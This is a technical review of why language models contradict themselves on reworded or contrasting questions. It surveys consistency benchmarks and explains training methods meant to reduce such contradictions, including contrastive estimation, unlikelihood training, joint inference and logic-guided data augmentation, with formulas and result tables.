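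*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) tested models on CONDAQA without training them on it. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 45.9% of questions correctly on all four versions of the passage, and Llama-3.3-70B answered 48.5%, compared with 81.6% for people. These are the most recent models here with published scores on the dataset's full development set, and both are well behind the current generation.

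Newer models improved on their predecessors. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report group accuracies on the test set of 2.2% for BERT-large, 13.6% for RoBERTa-large and 30.2% for the 770-million-parameter UnifiedQA-v2, all trained on CONDAQA. But the newer models shared the older ones' weakness. For example, o3-mini was right on both the original passage and its paraphrase for 69.6% of questions, but on both the original and the version with a changed target of negation for only 55.5%.

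Jiang and Zhai's ordering test rewords "in front of" statements as "behind" statements. A program generates the passages, so they can be made longer without changing the rule the model must apply. With four names, GPT-4.1 had a mean accuracy of 98.3% and got both versions right in 97.0% of pairs. With 1,024 names, its mean accuracy was 73.1%, its two answers agreed in 67.3% of pairs, and both were right in 56.8%.

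The question is easier than it looks because it always concerns the two people at the ends of the line. If a statement places one of them in front of anyone, that person must be first, so one statement is enough to answer the question. GPT-4.1 may have failed on long lists because it didn't find that statement or misinterpreted it, so its failures don't show that it cannot follow a chain of a thousand comparisons.

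Shuffling the names and statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting every statement in its converse form lowered accuracy by another 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original passages fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. A ranking of models by consistency can therefore depend on which pair of words the test uses.

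In a second test, Jiang and Zhai had models apply a list of if-then rules about invented words. As the list grew from 32 to 64 rules, GPT-4.1's agreement between two phrasings of the rules rose from 68.5% to 88.5%, but its mean accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. At 64 rules, it was right on both phrasings in 44.5% of pairs and wrong on both in 44.0%, so about half of the agreement was shared error.

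### Reasoning before answering

Recent models can reason at length in writing before they answer, and users can often set how much effort they spend on it. On the ordering test, this reasoning removed nearly all contradictions for lists of up to 1,024 names. The table gives Jiang and Zhai's results for GPT-5.4, with accuracy on the original and reworded passages.

| Effort | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 names | Agreement | Accuracy, 2,048 names | Agreement |
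|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 79.2% | 67.0% / 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 96.0% | 64.5% / 53.0% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 98.4% | 85.0% / 61.5% | 68.5% |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% | 67.0% |

At 2,048 names, agreement with high effort fell to 67.0%. The longer passages may not be the only reason, because the rewording also changed. In the shorter passages for this model, the rewritten statements all concerned one end of the line, but at 2,048 names they were scattered along it. The scattering could have made the reworded passages harder, and accuracy on them was 29 points lower than on the originals.

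Low effort produced the highest agreement at 2,048 names, but much of that agreement was on wrong answers. By the formulas for pairs given earlier, GPT-5.4 with low effort was right on both versions in about 50% of pairs and wrong on both in about 32%. With high effort, it was right on both in about 63% and wrong on both in 4%.

Measured consistency also depends on whether the model finishes its reasoning. With a limit of 24,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, Qwen3.5-27B gave consistent answers on 99.9% of the pairs in which it completed both answers, but on only 75.4% of all pairs if the unfinished ones count as disagreements.

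Outside the ordering test, the benefit of high effort is uneven. High effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's group accuracy on Gu and Chen's logic questions by 25 points but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4's group accuracy rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some".

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off. On GSM8K's school mathematics, thinking raised the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording by more than it raised accuracy. On MMLU, it lowered that share by 10.9 points on average and accuracy by only 3.0 points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU rose by 6.2 points with thinking, while its share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 4.4 points. Reasoning may help more when the answer can be worked out from the prompt than when the model has to recall a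 fact, but GPT-5.4's losses on "all" and "some" don't fit that explanation.

### Whether reworded questions are still the same question

If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a different answer may be correct, and the apparent contradiction is an error in the test. This is a serious objection to studies that use one language model to write thousands of paraphrases for others. *On Robustness and Reliability* defends the quality of its paraphrases by noting that the number of distinct answers grew steadily as paraphrases were added. But that number can't fall when a wording is added, and faulty paraphrases would also make it grow. A more persuasive sign is that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, so quality at least did not decline along the list. The researchers call for manual checks.

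Faghih and colleagues had two other models check that each rewording was equivalent, and human annotators agreed with the verdicts on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Even so, if 2.5% of the approved rewordings were faulty, between 14% and 20% of groups with 7 to 10 wordings would contain at least one faulty rewording. That could explain part of the 20% to 24% of mixed results on the mathematics and tool-use tests, but only where the fault also changed whether the model's answer was marked right. It is too small to explain the 55% on TruthfulQA.

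They also tested whether random sampling alone explained the changes in results. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B's results differed 6.6% of the time between two attempts at the same wording and 17.2% of the time between attempts at two different wordings. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly.

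Rewording a question can also make it harder or easier without changing its meaning. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CONDAQA and DROP and compared them with the human-written versions. Researchers in the field often preferred the generated edits, which followed the instructions more closely, but the generated edits were mostly easier for models. GPT-4o's group accuracy on CONDAQA was 47.7% with generated edits and 37.2% with human ones, and on DROP it was 60.0% and 34.0%. Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the generated edits on CONDAQA, scoring 36.4% compared with 51.2% on the human ones. The CONDAQA comparison covers only a few dozen groups, so a single group can change a score by over two points.

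Machine-written question groups may overstate inconsistency if they change the meaning, or understate it if they are too easy, and it isn't known which effect is larger. These problems give little reason to doubt that models contradicted themselves on the ordering test, where the two statements are equivalent by definition, or on CONDAQA, where people did much better on the same groups.

### Frequency and cause

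These tests can show how often a model contradicts itself and under what conditions, but the same number of contradictions can have very different causes. For example, GPT-5.4's group accuracy on the logic questions was unchanged with high effort. Most of its errors on nested negation disappeared, but it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some". Gu and Chen found this only by reading the answers.

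Answers to yes-or-no questions are especially ambiguous. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that "no" is at once a verdict, a particular word and the last option printed. If a model answers "no" more often after a rewording, the cause may be a different judgment or a bias toward that word or position. Huang studied moral dilemmas and attributes the bias to order and wording. Takayama and colleagues found that some of the tendencies they measured were already present in pretrained models, so those tendencies did not originate in the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training did not fully remove them.

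Some contradictions may also come from uncertainty. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question without changing the question itself. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that stayed the same were more often correct. On simple arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, averaged over 16 models. On high-school statistics, the figure was only 60%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If a model contradicts itself because it has no firm answer, it needs knowledge or skill more than it needs consistency.

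If models are ordinarily trained on related questions as though they were unrelated, as Dua and colleagues propose, we would also expect many of these contradictions. Testing this explanation requires changing how a model is trained while keeping the questions the same.

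## Training on groups of contrasting questions with known answers

Dua and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021. They gave T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, ordinary supervised training on a reading dataset, then continued training it with losses that use several questions or answers from a group. T5-large is very small by current standards, so its scores are out of date. But they tried up to seven ways of using the same question groups, which helps separate the possible causes of improvement.

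### Adding a comparison to ordinary training

The losses adapt contrastive estimation, which Noah Smith and Jason Eisner introduced in 2005 for learning the structure of language from unlabelled text. Smith and Eisner rearranged real text to make ungrammatical neighbours with similar content, and trained a model to score the real text above its neighbours. Dua and colleagues do the same with question-answer pairs. For a question q with correct answer a, and a set N of closely related pairs that includes the correct one, training raises

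log [ ψ(q, a) / Σ_N ψ(q′, a′) ]

As before, ψ(q, a) is the probability the model assigns to answer a given question q and its passage. The formula has the same form as the one for maximum likelihood training, but its denominator contains a few easily confused question-answer pairs instead of every possible answer to one question.

Used alone, contrastive estimation did much worse than maximum likelihood training. The reason is that the ratio depends only on how the scores in N compare with one another. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the wrong one 0.1 gets a ratio of 0.8, but so does a model that gives them 0.004 and 0.001. The second model would almost certainly answer with something else entirely, and nothing in the loss discourages that. Dua and colleagues therefore add the two losses together:

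L = α₁ L_MLE + α₂ L_CE

The maximum likelihood term, L_MLE, favours the correct answer over all other text, and the contrastive term, L_CE, concentrates on the mistakes the model is most likely to make. Both terms have a weight of 1 in the experiments.

### Five choices of what to compare

Suppose q1 asks whether Marsilea or Brabejum has more species, and q2 asks which has fewer. The correct answers are a1 (Marsilea) and a2 (Brabejum), and a model gives these probabilities:

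| | a1: Marsilea | a2: Brabejum |
|---|---|---|
| q1: more species | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| q2: fewer species | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the model answers each question separately, it outputs "Marsilea" both times and gets q2 wrong. The change of wording made Marsilea less likely and Brabejum more likely, but not by enough to change the answer. The five versions of the loss differ in which of these numbers they compare. The ratios below are for q2 and its correct answer, a2.

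The **answer-conditional** loss keeps the question fixed and compares answers along a row. The ratio is 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40), or 0.44, which is below 0.5 because the model prefers the wrong answer.

The **question-conditional** loss keeps the answer fixed and compares questions down a column. The ratio is 0.40 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 0.57, which can be read as the chance that "Brabejum" belongs to the "fewer" question rather than the "more" question. This ratio is above a half even though the model answers q2 wrongly, so a model could do well on this loss and still give wrong answers. The maximum likelihood term is therefore particularly important with this loss.

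The **two-way** loss takes the logarithms of both ratios and adds them.

The **full-partition** loss compares a correct pair with every wrong pair in the group in a single ratio. The ratio is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.50), or 0.33. The denominator excludes the score for q1 and a1 because that pair is also correct.

The **joint** loss scores both correct pairs at once. It multiplies their probabilities, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and divides by the sum of the products for all six ways of choosing two cells from the table. That sum is 1.19, so the ratio is 0.20. The largest of the six products, 0.30, comes from choosing "Marsilea" for both questions, which is contradictory. Dua and colleagues use this loss only for groups with two correct pairs, because the number of combinations grows too quickly in larger groups.

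Two of those six combinations contain the same question twice, so they aren't possible sets of answers to the two questions. Without them, the denominator would be 0.81 and the ratio 0.30, which is exactly the product of the two answer-conditional ratios (0.67 for q1 and 0.44 for q2), so the joint loss would be equivalent to the answer-conditional loss.

The answer-conditional loss also differs from the other four in that each of its terms contains only one question. The group only supplies a plausible wrong answer, so this is not joint training. If this loss did as well as the others, comparing questions during training would be unnecessary.

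### Unlikelihood training

A simpler way to use a tempting wrong answer is to train the model to give it a lower probability. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea to stop language models from repeating themselves. When an ordinarily trained model always chose the most probable next word, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. An extra term in the training loss lowers the probability of selected words, such as those that have already appeared.

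Dua and colleagues apply the term to the wrong answers in a question group. Alongside the maximum likelihood term, training raises

Σ log(1 − p(c | q))

where the sum runs over the group's wrong answers c to question q. In the example, the term for q2 is log(1 − 0.50), or −0.69. If training cut the probability of "Marsilea" to 0.20, it would rise to −0.22.

Unlikelihood training is closely related to the answer-conditional loss, which splits into two parts:

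log [ p(a | q) / Σ_c p(c | q) ] = log p(a | q) − log Σ_c p(c | q)

Here c runs over all the group's answers, including the correct one. The first part is the maximum likelihood term, and the second lowers the total probability of the group's answers. Dua and colleagues describe the second part as essentially the logarithm of an unlikelihood term. But they apply unlikelihood at each step as the model writes an answer, whereas the answer-conditional loss scores whole answers. This may matter when right and wrong answers share words, as "Category A" and "Category B" do, because a penalty at each step could also penalize the shared word.

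Dua and colleagues see two drawbacks in unlikelihood training. It has no obvious way to use the other questions in a group, and the probability it takes from a wrong answer doesn't necessarily go to the right one. The answer-conditional loss shares the second drawback to a lesser degree. With two candidates, it pushes the right answer up as strongly as it pushes the wrong one down, while the unlikelihood term only pushes the wrong one down. But if the probability of "Marsilea" for q2 fell from 0.50 to 0.20 and all of the difference went to some third answer, the answer-conditional ratio would still improve from 0.44 to 0.67. Both methods rely on the maximum likelihood term to keep probability from going to other answers.

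### Finding and generating question groups

Most of the questions that a dataset already has about the same passage are too different to form useful groups for this training. If one question begins with "where" and another with "how many", a model can match each to its answer by noticing that one answer is a place and the other a number. Dua and colleagues wanted groups in which a model could match questions to answers only by using the questions' meaning.

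ROPES (Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019, *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*) already contains many such groups. Crowd workers read background passages about causes and effects, mostly from science, described a new situation to which the passage applied, then wrote questions that required both texts. One passage explains that animals pollinate more efficiently than wind. In the situation, category A flowers spread their pollen by wind and category B flowers by animals. A question asks whether category B flowers would have more or less efficient fertilization than category A flowers. The instructions encouraged workers to write minimal pairs, so a second question swaps A and B, which changes the answer from "more" to "less".

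To recover these pairs, Dua and colleagues grouped questions that had different answers but similar vocabulary. They measured similarity by dividing the number of different words two questions share by the number that appear in either, and required a result of at least 0.8. Swapping A and B leaves the vocabulary unchanged and gives a result of 1. Changing "more likely" to "less likely" in a question of 13 different words gives 12/14, or 0.86. When one word is replaced by a new one like this, a question needs at least nine different words to pass.

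HotpotQA has few natural pairs, but its comparison questions are easy to reverse. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, obtained them by showing crowd workers paragraphs about two similar things, such as two basketball players, and asking for a question that compares them. By design, about a quarter of the dataset's questions were to be of this kind. Many name both possible answers, as in "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Dua and colleagues wrote rules that find the two candidates and then change the question in one of three ways:

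- replace a comparing word with its opposite ("faster" becomes "slower")
- negate the main verb ("played" becomes "didn't play")
- swap the two things compared, when the answer is a word like "shorter" or "longer"

The correct answer to the new question is the candidate that was wrong for the original, so nobody has to write a new answer. This works only if exactly one of the two candidates is right for each question. If two players had appeared for the same number of teams, for instance, neither question would have a correct answer.

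When no rule could reverse a question, Dua and colleagues sampled wrong answers from the ordinarily trained model. Because the model had already learned the training answers, it tended to repeat the same answer, so they forced more variety in the first few steps of each answer. Each of these groups contains several answers but only one question, so only the answer-conditional loss and unlikelihood training can use them.

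Language models can now write contrasting questions without such rules. For *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, for similar questions with different answers. For example, "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" becomes a question about the lyrics. The researchers discarded candidates that changed more than three words, that a second model classified as paraphrases, or that added words such as "first" or "not", which often made questions unanswerable. Human annotators then checked or supplied most of the answers.

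They used the resulting questions to test a retriever, a program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages for another model to use in answering. With these passages, the second model correctly answered 63% of the questions the retriever was trained on, but only 20% to 25% of the edited versions. About 70% of the passages retrieved for a question and its edited version were the same. Training the retriever to tell paraphrases apart from questions with different meanings improved its results on the edited questions without harming its results on the standard test. The training loss compares questions, but it trains the retriever, not the model that answers.

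### ROPES: the same questions with a different loss

ROPES is the cleaner test of the losses because Dua and colleagues grouped existing training questions without adding new ones. Further training alone doesn't explain the gains either, since continued maximum likelihood training never improved the model. The table shows results for T5-large. Accuracy is exact match, the share of answers that match the reference word for word. The development set is data kept out of training to compare methods.

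| Training | Accuracy, development | Group accuracy, development | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 65.7% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| with unlikelihood | 68.3% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| with answer-conditional loss | 74.5% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| with question-conditional loss | 76.6% | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| with two-way loss | 73.5% | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| with joint loss | 72.5% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
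| with full-partition loss | 75.1% | 63.2% | 59.6% |

On the development set, the question-conditional loss raised accuracy by 10.9 points and group accuracy by 12.6. The answer-conditional loss, which doesn't compare questions, raised accuracy by 8.8 points. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from using the partner question's answer as a wrong answer, and comparing questions added about two points. The two-way loss, which combines both comparisons, did worse than either one alone, possibly because the contrastive terms together count twice as much as the maximum likelihood term when every weight is set to 1.

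The formulas for pairs given earlier show where the gain occurred. Treating the 1,688 development questions as 844 pairs, as Johnson and Marasović do in their later reanalysis, gives this breakdown:

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 52.1% | 27.2% | 20.7% |
| with question-conditional loss | 64.7% | 23.8% | 11.5% |

The method was proposed on the grounds that models don't respond to the word that reverses a question. A model with this flaw would give the same answer to both questions in a pair and get exactly one right. But the share of pairs with one right answer fell by only 3.4 points, while the share with two wrong answers fell by 9.2 points. Since most ROPES questions have only two sensible answers, in many of the pairs with two wrong answers the model had probably responded to the difference between the questions but swapped the answers.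 These are net changes, so some pairs may have gone from two wrong answers to one while others went from one to none. Still, the gain didn't come mainly from replacing repeated answers with different ones.

The improvement on the test set was much smaller, at 3.8 points. With 1,710 test questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 3.3 points if the questions are treated as independent, so the gain is probably real but could be very small. Lin and colleagues had used different people to write the training and test questions, after finding that models scored well by learning the habits of individual writers. Test accuracy is also low compared with the 82.7% that people scored, and guessing between the two sensible answers would get about half of the questions right.

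Scores on a development set can be too high if researchers use the set to choose between versions of a model. To rule this out, Dua and colleagues also set aside part of the training data for those choices and kept the original development set for a final test. In that test, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.5% with the question-conditional loss, and to 69.0% with unlikelihood. The paper's reported gain of "up to 9%" comes from this result. Since the gain remained without tuning on the development set, such tuning is unlikely to explain why the gain on the official test set was smaller. Dua and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a large difference between the training and test questions.

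### HotpotQA: extra questions and a different loss

For HotpotQA's comparison questions, Dua and colleagues generated reversed questions as extra training data and changed the loss. To separate the effects of these changes, they also trained a model on the extra questions with maximum likelihood alone.

| Training | Accuracy, development | Group accuracy, development | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
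| Maximum likelihood, original questions | 81.8% | 51.2% | 70.8% |
| with extra questions | 84.9% | 76.7% | 73.9% |
| with unlikelihood | 87.1% | 85.4% | 74.3% |
| with answer-conditional loss | 87.4% | 85.7% | 75.7% |
| with question-conditional loss | 88.3% | 87.3% | 77.1% |
| with two-way loss | 87.9% | 83.9% | 74.1% |
| with joint loss | 88.3% | 87.0% | 76.8% |
| with full-partition loss | 87.2% | 85.9% | 75.8% |

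Group accuracy rose by 36.1 points between the first row and the question-conditional loss. The extra questions alone produced 25.5 of those points, or about 70%. Unlikelihood training added 8.7, and the question-conditional loss added the last 1.9. Only those 1.9 points could come from comparing questions, and the answer-conditional loss, which doesn't compare them, scored only 1.6 points below the question-conditional loss.

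The 6.3-point gain in test accuracy breaks down differently. The extra questions account for 3.1 points, unlikelihood added only 0.4, and the question-conditional loss scored another 2.8 points higher. Dua and colleagues report no group accuracy for the test set, so readers can't check whether the large gains on pairs carried over to it.

The accuracy and group accuracy columns can't cover the same questions. If 81.8% of all the answers in a set of pairs were right, the 18.2% that were wrong could affect at most 36.4% of the pairs, so group accuracy would be at least 63.6%. It was 51.2%, so the accuracy column must mainly cover the original questions. If so, when the first model got an original question right, it also got the reversed version right about 63% of the time. This rises to 90% with the extra questions, 98% with unlikelihood and 99% with the question-conditional loss. These figures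 are approximate because about 7% of the questions had no partner. With unlikelihood, the model almost never got the original question right and the reversed one wrong, so a better loss could raise group accuracy much further only by getting more of the original questions right.

The same rules generated the reversed questions for both training and development. The first model wasn't trained on phrasings like "didn't play", so some of the 25.5-point gain may just reflect familiarity with machine-made questions. Reversed questions written by people would show how much of the gain depends on the rules, but the experiment doesn't include any.

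Dua and colleagues write that all of the contrastive losses outperform both unlikelihood and the extra questions alone, but in their table the two-way loss is 1.5 points below unlikelihood on group accuracy and 0.2 points below it on test accuracy.

The choice of training data affected test scores more than any of these losses did. A T5-large trained on all of HotpotQA had an F1 score of 81.1 on the whole development set but only 65.1 on the comparison test questions. Training only on comparison questions raised the comparison score to 77.9, and the question-conditional loss raised it to 84.3.

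### Choosing the answers together

Choosing the answers to a pair of questions together, which Dua and colleagues call joint inference, can remove some contradictions without new training. For a comparison question, their rules generate its reverse and extract the two candidate answers. The model scores all four question-answer combinations, and a program then picks the assignment with the highest total score that gives each question a different answer.

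With the example scores above, the correct pairing has a total of 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and the swapped pairing has 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. The program therefore chooses "Marsilea" for "more" and "Brabejum" for "fewer", although the model would have answered "Marsilea" to both. The question-conditional loss trains the model to score each correct answer higher with its own question than with the other one. When both answers meet this condition, as they do here, the correct pairing must have the higher total.

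Joint inference raised the F1 score of the model with ordinary training from 79 to 85.5, almost the same as the 85.8 that contrastive estimation achieved when answering questions separately. It helped the other models too:

| Training | F1, answered separately | F1, joint inference |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 79.0 | 85.5 |
| with extra questions | 82.3 | 87.5 |
| with unlikelihood | 84.4 | 89.1 |
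| with contrastive estimation | 85.8 | 90.1 |

(The paper labels these as development scores, but they are close to the test scores in its main results.)

When a model gives the same candidate answer to both questions, it gets one right. Joint inference instead gets both right or both wrong, so it raises accuracy on these pairs only if it chooses the correct pairing more than half the time. The gain of 6.5 points therefore suggests that the ordinarily trained model had information about the difference between the questions that its separate answers didn't show. But some of the gain could come from joint inference restricting the model's answers to the two candidates. Letting the model choose between the candidates independently for each question would have separated these effects.

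Joint inference can also make the answers worse. Suppose the scores for q2 were 0.80 for Marsilea and 0.10 for Brabejum, with q1 unchanged. The correct pairing would total 0.70 and the swapped one 1.10, so joint inference would get both questions wrong, while the model would get one right by answering them separately. Joint inference also requires knowing in advance that the two questions have different answers, which is easy for "more" and "less" but not for questions in general.

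*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) applies a broader form of joint inference to newer models. The method looks for the most probable set of answers to many inputs, where the probability of each answer depends on the earlier inputs and their answers. The inputs are ordinary task examples, not contrasting questions, so no rule requires any two answers to differ.

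### When the alternatives are not real alternatives

Contrastive estimation had almost no effect on results for Quoref, the dataset about pronouns. T5-large had an F1 score of 84.8 with maximum likelihood training, 83.9 with unlikelihood training and 85.0 with contrastive estimation. Dua and colleagues think the 0.2-point gain is probably noise.

They had no contrasting questions for Quoref, so they used wrong answers sampled from the model. They attribute the result to the model assigning so much probability to its first choice that sampling did not produce useful alternatives. Its best answer was typically at least eight times as probable as its second on Quoref, but less than twice as probable on the HotpotQA comparison questions. Most of the samples they read were ungrammatical variants of the top answer, and training a model to reject such variants teaches it little about the question.

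A similar problem appeared when they sampled wrong answers for all of HotpotQA. F1 rose from 81.1 to 82.5 with one sampled answer per question and 83.3 with two, then fell to 82.1 with three and 81.8 with four. On average, the samples for a question contained only two distinct answers, and the rest were ungrammatical variants.

The difference between datasets is more likely due to the real competing answers in the ROPES groups than to the model's high confidence on Quoref. Confidence doesn't fully explain it, because by the same measure the model was nearly as sure of its first choice on ROPES, where gains were large. The Quoref result therefore shows the limits of sampling wrong answers, but it doesn't test joint training, because the model never saw two contrasting questions together. Gardner and colleagues' hand-edited Quoref passages show that real contrasts are possible on that dataset.

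### Later uses of the same idea

No published study appears to have repeated the method on a current large model. Johnson and Marasović used the combined loss on CONDAQA in 2023, but with UnifiedQA-v2, a model from 2022. A repeat would be informative because Gu and Chen found that newer models still contradict themselves on reformulated questions.

The most closely related work uses instructions rather than questions about passages. In *IOPO*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of instructions that differ in a few requirements, each with its own suitable response. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model to prefer a better response to a worse one for a single instruction. IOPO instead trains it to prefer the two correct pairings of instruction and response to the two swapped ones. Apart from an adjustment for the model's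 original probabilities, IOPO makes the same comparison as joint inference, but it multiplies probabilities where joint inference adds them. In the Marsilea example, it would compare 0.60 × 0.40 with 0.30 × 0.50.

On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, IOPO scored 59.9% with Qwen2-7B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52.7% and 71.5% for DPO. Part of the Llama gap arose because DPO lowered the model's score from 74.3%. IOPO also did better than a version of DPO that used the same instructions and responses, so extra data doesn't explain its lead. Removing the comparison between instructions lowered the IFEval score by 3.2 points for Qwen2-7B but only 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. As with the question-conditional loss on ROPES, comparing inputs seems to help, but how much varies. IOPO needed twice as much memory as DPO and took 34 hours to train instead of 26, because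 the model has to score all four combinations. The tests graded single instructions, so they don't show whether the model got both members of a pair right more often.

Researchers who train models on images face the same questions about how to build contrast pairs. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) pairs two slightly different images with two descriptions and treats each image as correct for its own description, so that a model can't succeed just by learning to reject edited images. Dua and colleagues' groups protect against the same shortcut, since each machine-made question is the right match for one of the answers. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that contrasting images from a generator or a search often differ in too many ways, so a model can tell them apart without examining the relevant detail. It instead edits one small part of an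 image, much as the rules for HotpotQA change one word.

Likelihood and contrastive terms are also still used together. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) trains a model to write the reasoning that leads from a problem to a given answer. With the likelihood term alone, the model tended to ignore the given answer and sometimes wrote reasoning that led to a different one. The researchers added a contrastive term that requires reasoning with a correct result to be more probable, by a set margin, than reasoning with an incorrect one. Both are reasoning for the same problem, so this loss, like the answer-conditional one, never compares two questions.

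## Supervised training with logic rules, implied questions and paraphrases

In Dua and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, adding reversed questions to the training data raised group accuracy far more than changing the loss did. Other researchers have used known answers to train models on implication, transitivity and paraphrase. Some changed only the training data, while others also used a joint loss over related questions.

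### Implied questions

Ribeiro and colleagues generated their implied questions from existing questions and answers. For SQuAD, a dataset in which every answer is a phrase from a paragraph, a program combines a question and its answer into a statement, so "When did Zhenjin die?" and "1285" become "Zhenjin died in 1285." A parser picks out the parts of the statement, and rules turn one part into the answer to a new question, such as "Who died in 1285?" The new question can be about the subject, the direct object ("What did Denmark join in 1972?"), a describing word ("Which famine began in 1331?") or a prepositional phrase ("When did Edison receive a bid?").

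For photographs, the rules produce yes-or-no questions. When a question needs something that the answer excludes, the rules use another member of the answer's category in WordNet, a database of word meanings, such as "kitchen" for "bathroom". The rules yielded implied questions for 67.3% of VQA and 73.2% of SQuAD.

The models were from 2017 and 2018. After answering an original question correctly, three VQA models failed 25% to 28% of the implied questions. Four SQuAD models failed 27% to 29%, even though any overlap with the right answer counted as correct. The VQA models did worst on excluded alternatives, especially numbers. For example, after correctly counting one bird, a model should answer "no" to "Are there 2 birds?" The three models got such questions right only 22% to 35% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. Ribeiro and colleagues note that numbers appear in 12.3% of VQA's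 answers but only 0.3% of its questions, so the models had learned to produce numbers but had few training examples that required interpreting them.

They then retrained each model, adding one implied question for each training question that had one. To test whether the improvement extended beyond their own rules, they also asked people to write implied questions. The table gives averages over the models.

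| | VQA, before → after | SQuAD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-made implied questions right | 73.4% → 94.5% | 72.0% → 80.4% |
| Human-written implied questions right | 73.0% → 76.9% | 68.5% → 70.9% |
| Score on original questions | 63.7% → 63.4% | 80.1 → 79.5 (F1) |

On VQA, the gain on human-written questions was less than a fifth of the gain on rule-made ones. On SQuAD, it was a little over a quarter. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap on VQA, because the VQA models did about equally well on both kinds of question before retraining. Most of what they learned from retraining seems to have been specific to the rules. Some human-written questions were probably harder, though, since they included negation, comparisons and common sense (a double-decker bus has two levels).

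This method uses each implied question as an ordinary training example. The loss doesn't join the questions, and the model gets no information about which original question each implied one came from.

### Symmetry and transitivity

Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, added both new questions and a loss that links them to the originals. They used two rules. In their notation, q is a question, p a paragraph and a an answer. The symmetry rule is

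(q, p, a) → (q_sym, p, a_sym)

If a model answers a to a question, it should give the opposite answer to the reversed question. The transitivity rule is

(q₁, p, a₁) ∧ (q₂, p, a₂) → (q_trans, p, a_trans)

The transitivity rule applies when the effect in one question is the cause in another. If a tsunami makes wood more moist, and moist wood weathers more, then a tsunami leads to more weathering.

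Annotators wrote a dictionary of 64 pairs of opposites, such as "increase" and "decrease". A program reversed questions by swapping these words or by adding or removing "not". In WIQA, a dataset about how changes affect a process, a question contains a cause and an effect. Reversing one of them switches the answer between "more" and "less", while reversing both leaves it unchanged.

The full loss is

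L = L_task(X) + L_cons(X, X_aug)

L_task is the usual loss for wrong answers, X is the original data and X_aug the generated data. L_cons is a weighted sum of a symmetry loss and a transitivity loss:

L_sym = | log p(a | q, p) − log p(a_aug | q_aug, p) |

L_trans = | log p(a₁ | q₁, p) + log p(a₂ | q₂, p) − log p(a_trans | q_trans, p) |

Here p( ) is a probability, and the p inside the brackets is still the paragraph. The answers are the known correct ones. Because a model's probabilities mean little early in training, Asai and Hajishirzi switched on L_cons only after several passes through the data.

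One WIQA passage explains that sound enters the ear and hits a drum. The original question asks, "If the person has his ears more protected, will less sound be detected?" The answer is "more", meaning that the protection makes the stated effect more likely. With "less protected", the answer becomes "less". RoBERTa, a model from 2019, gave "more" a probability of 0.79 for the first question and 0.87 for the second. That leaves at most 0.13 for "less", the correct answer to the second question, so the symmetry loss is at least

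| ln 0.79 − ln 0.13 | = 1.80

After training with both the new questions and the added loss, the model assigned probabilities of 0.93 and 0.89 to the correct answers, for a loss of 0.04.

The symmetry loss is zero whenever the two probabilities match, even if both are 0.1. The task loss prevents that outcome. Suppose both questions are also ordinary training examples, and let x be the higher of the two log probabilities, y the lower and λ the weight on the symmetry loss. The total for the pair is

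−x − y + λ(x − y) = −(1 − λ)x − (1 + λ)y

With λ = 0.5, the largest weight in the paper, this equals −0.5x − 1.5y. The loss joins the questions only by putting three times as much weight on whichever one is harder for the model. For any λ below 1, making either correct answer more probable still lowers the loss.

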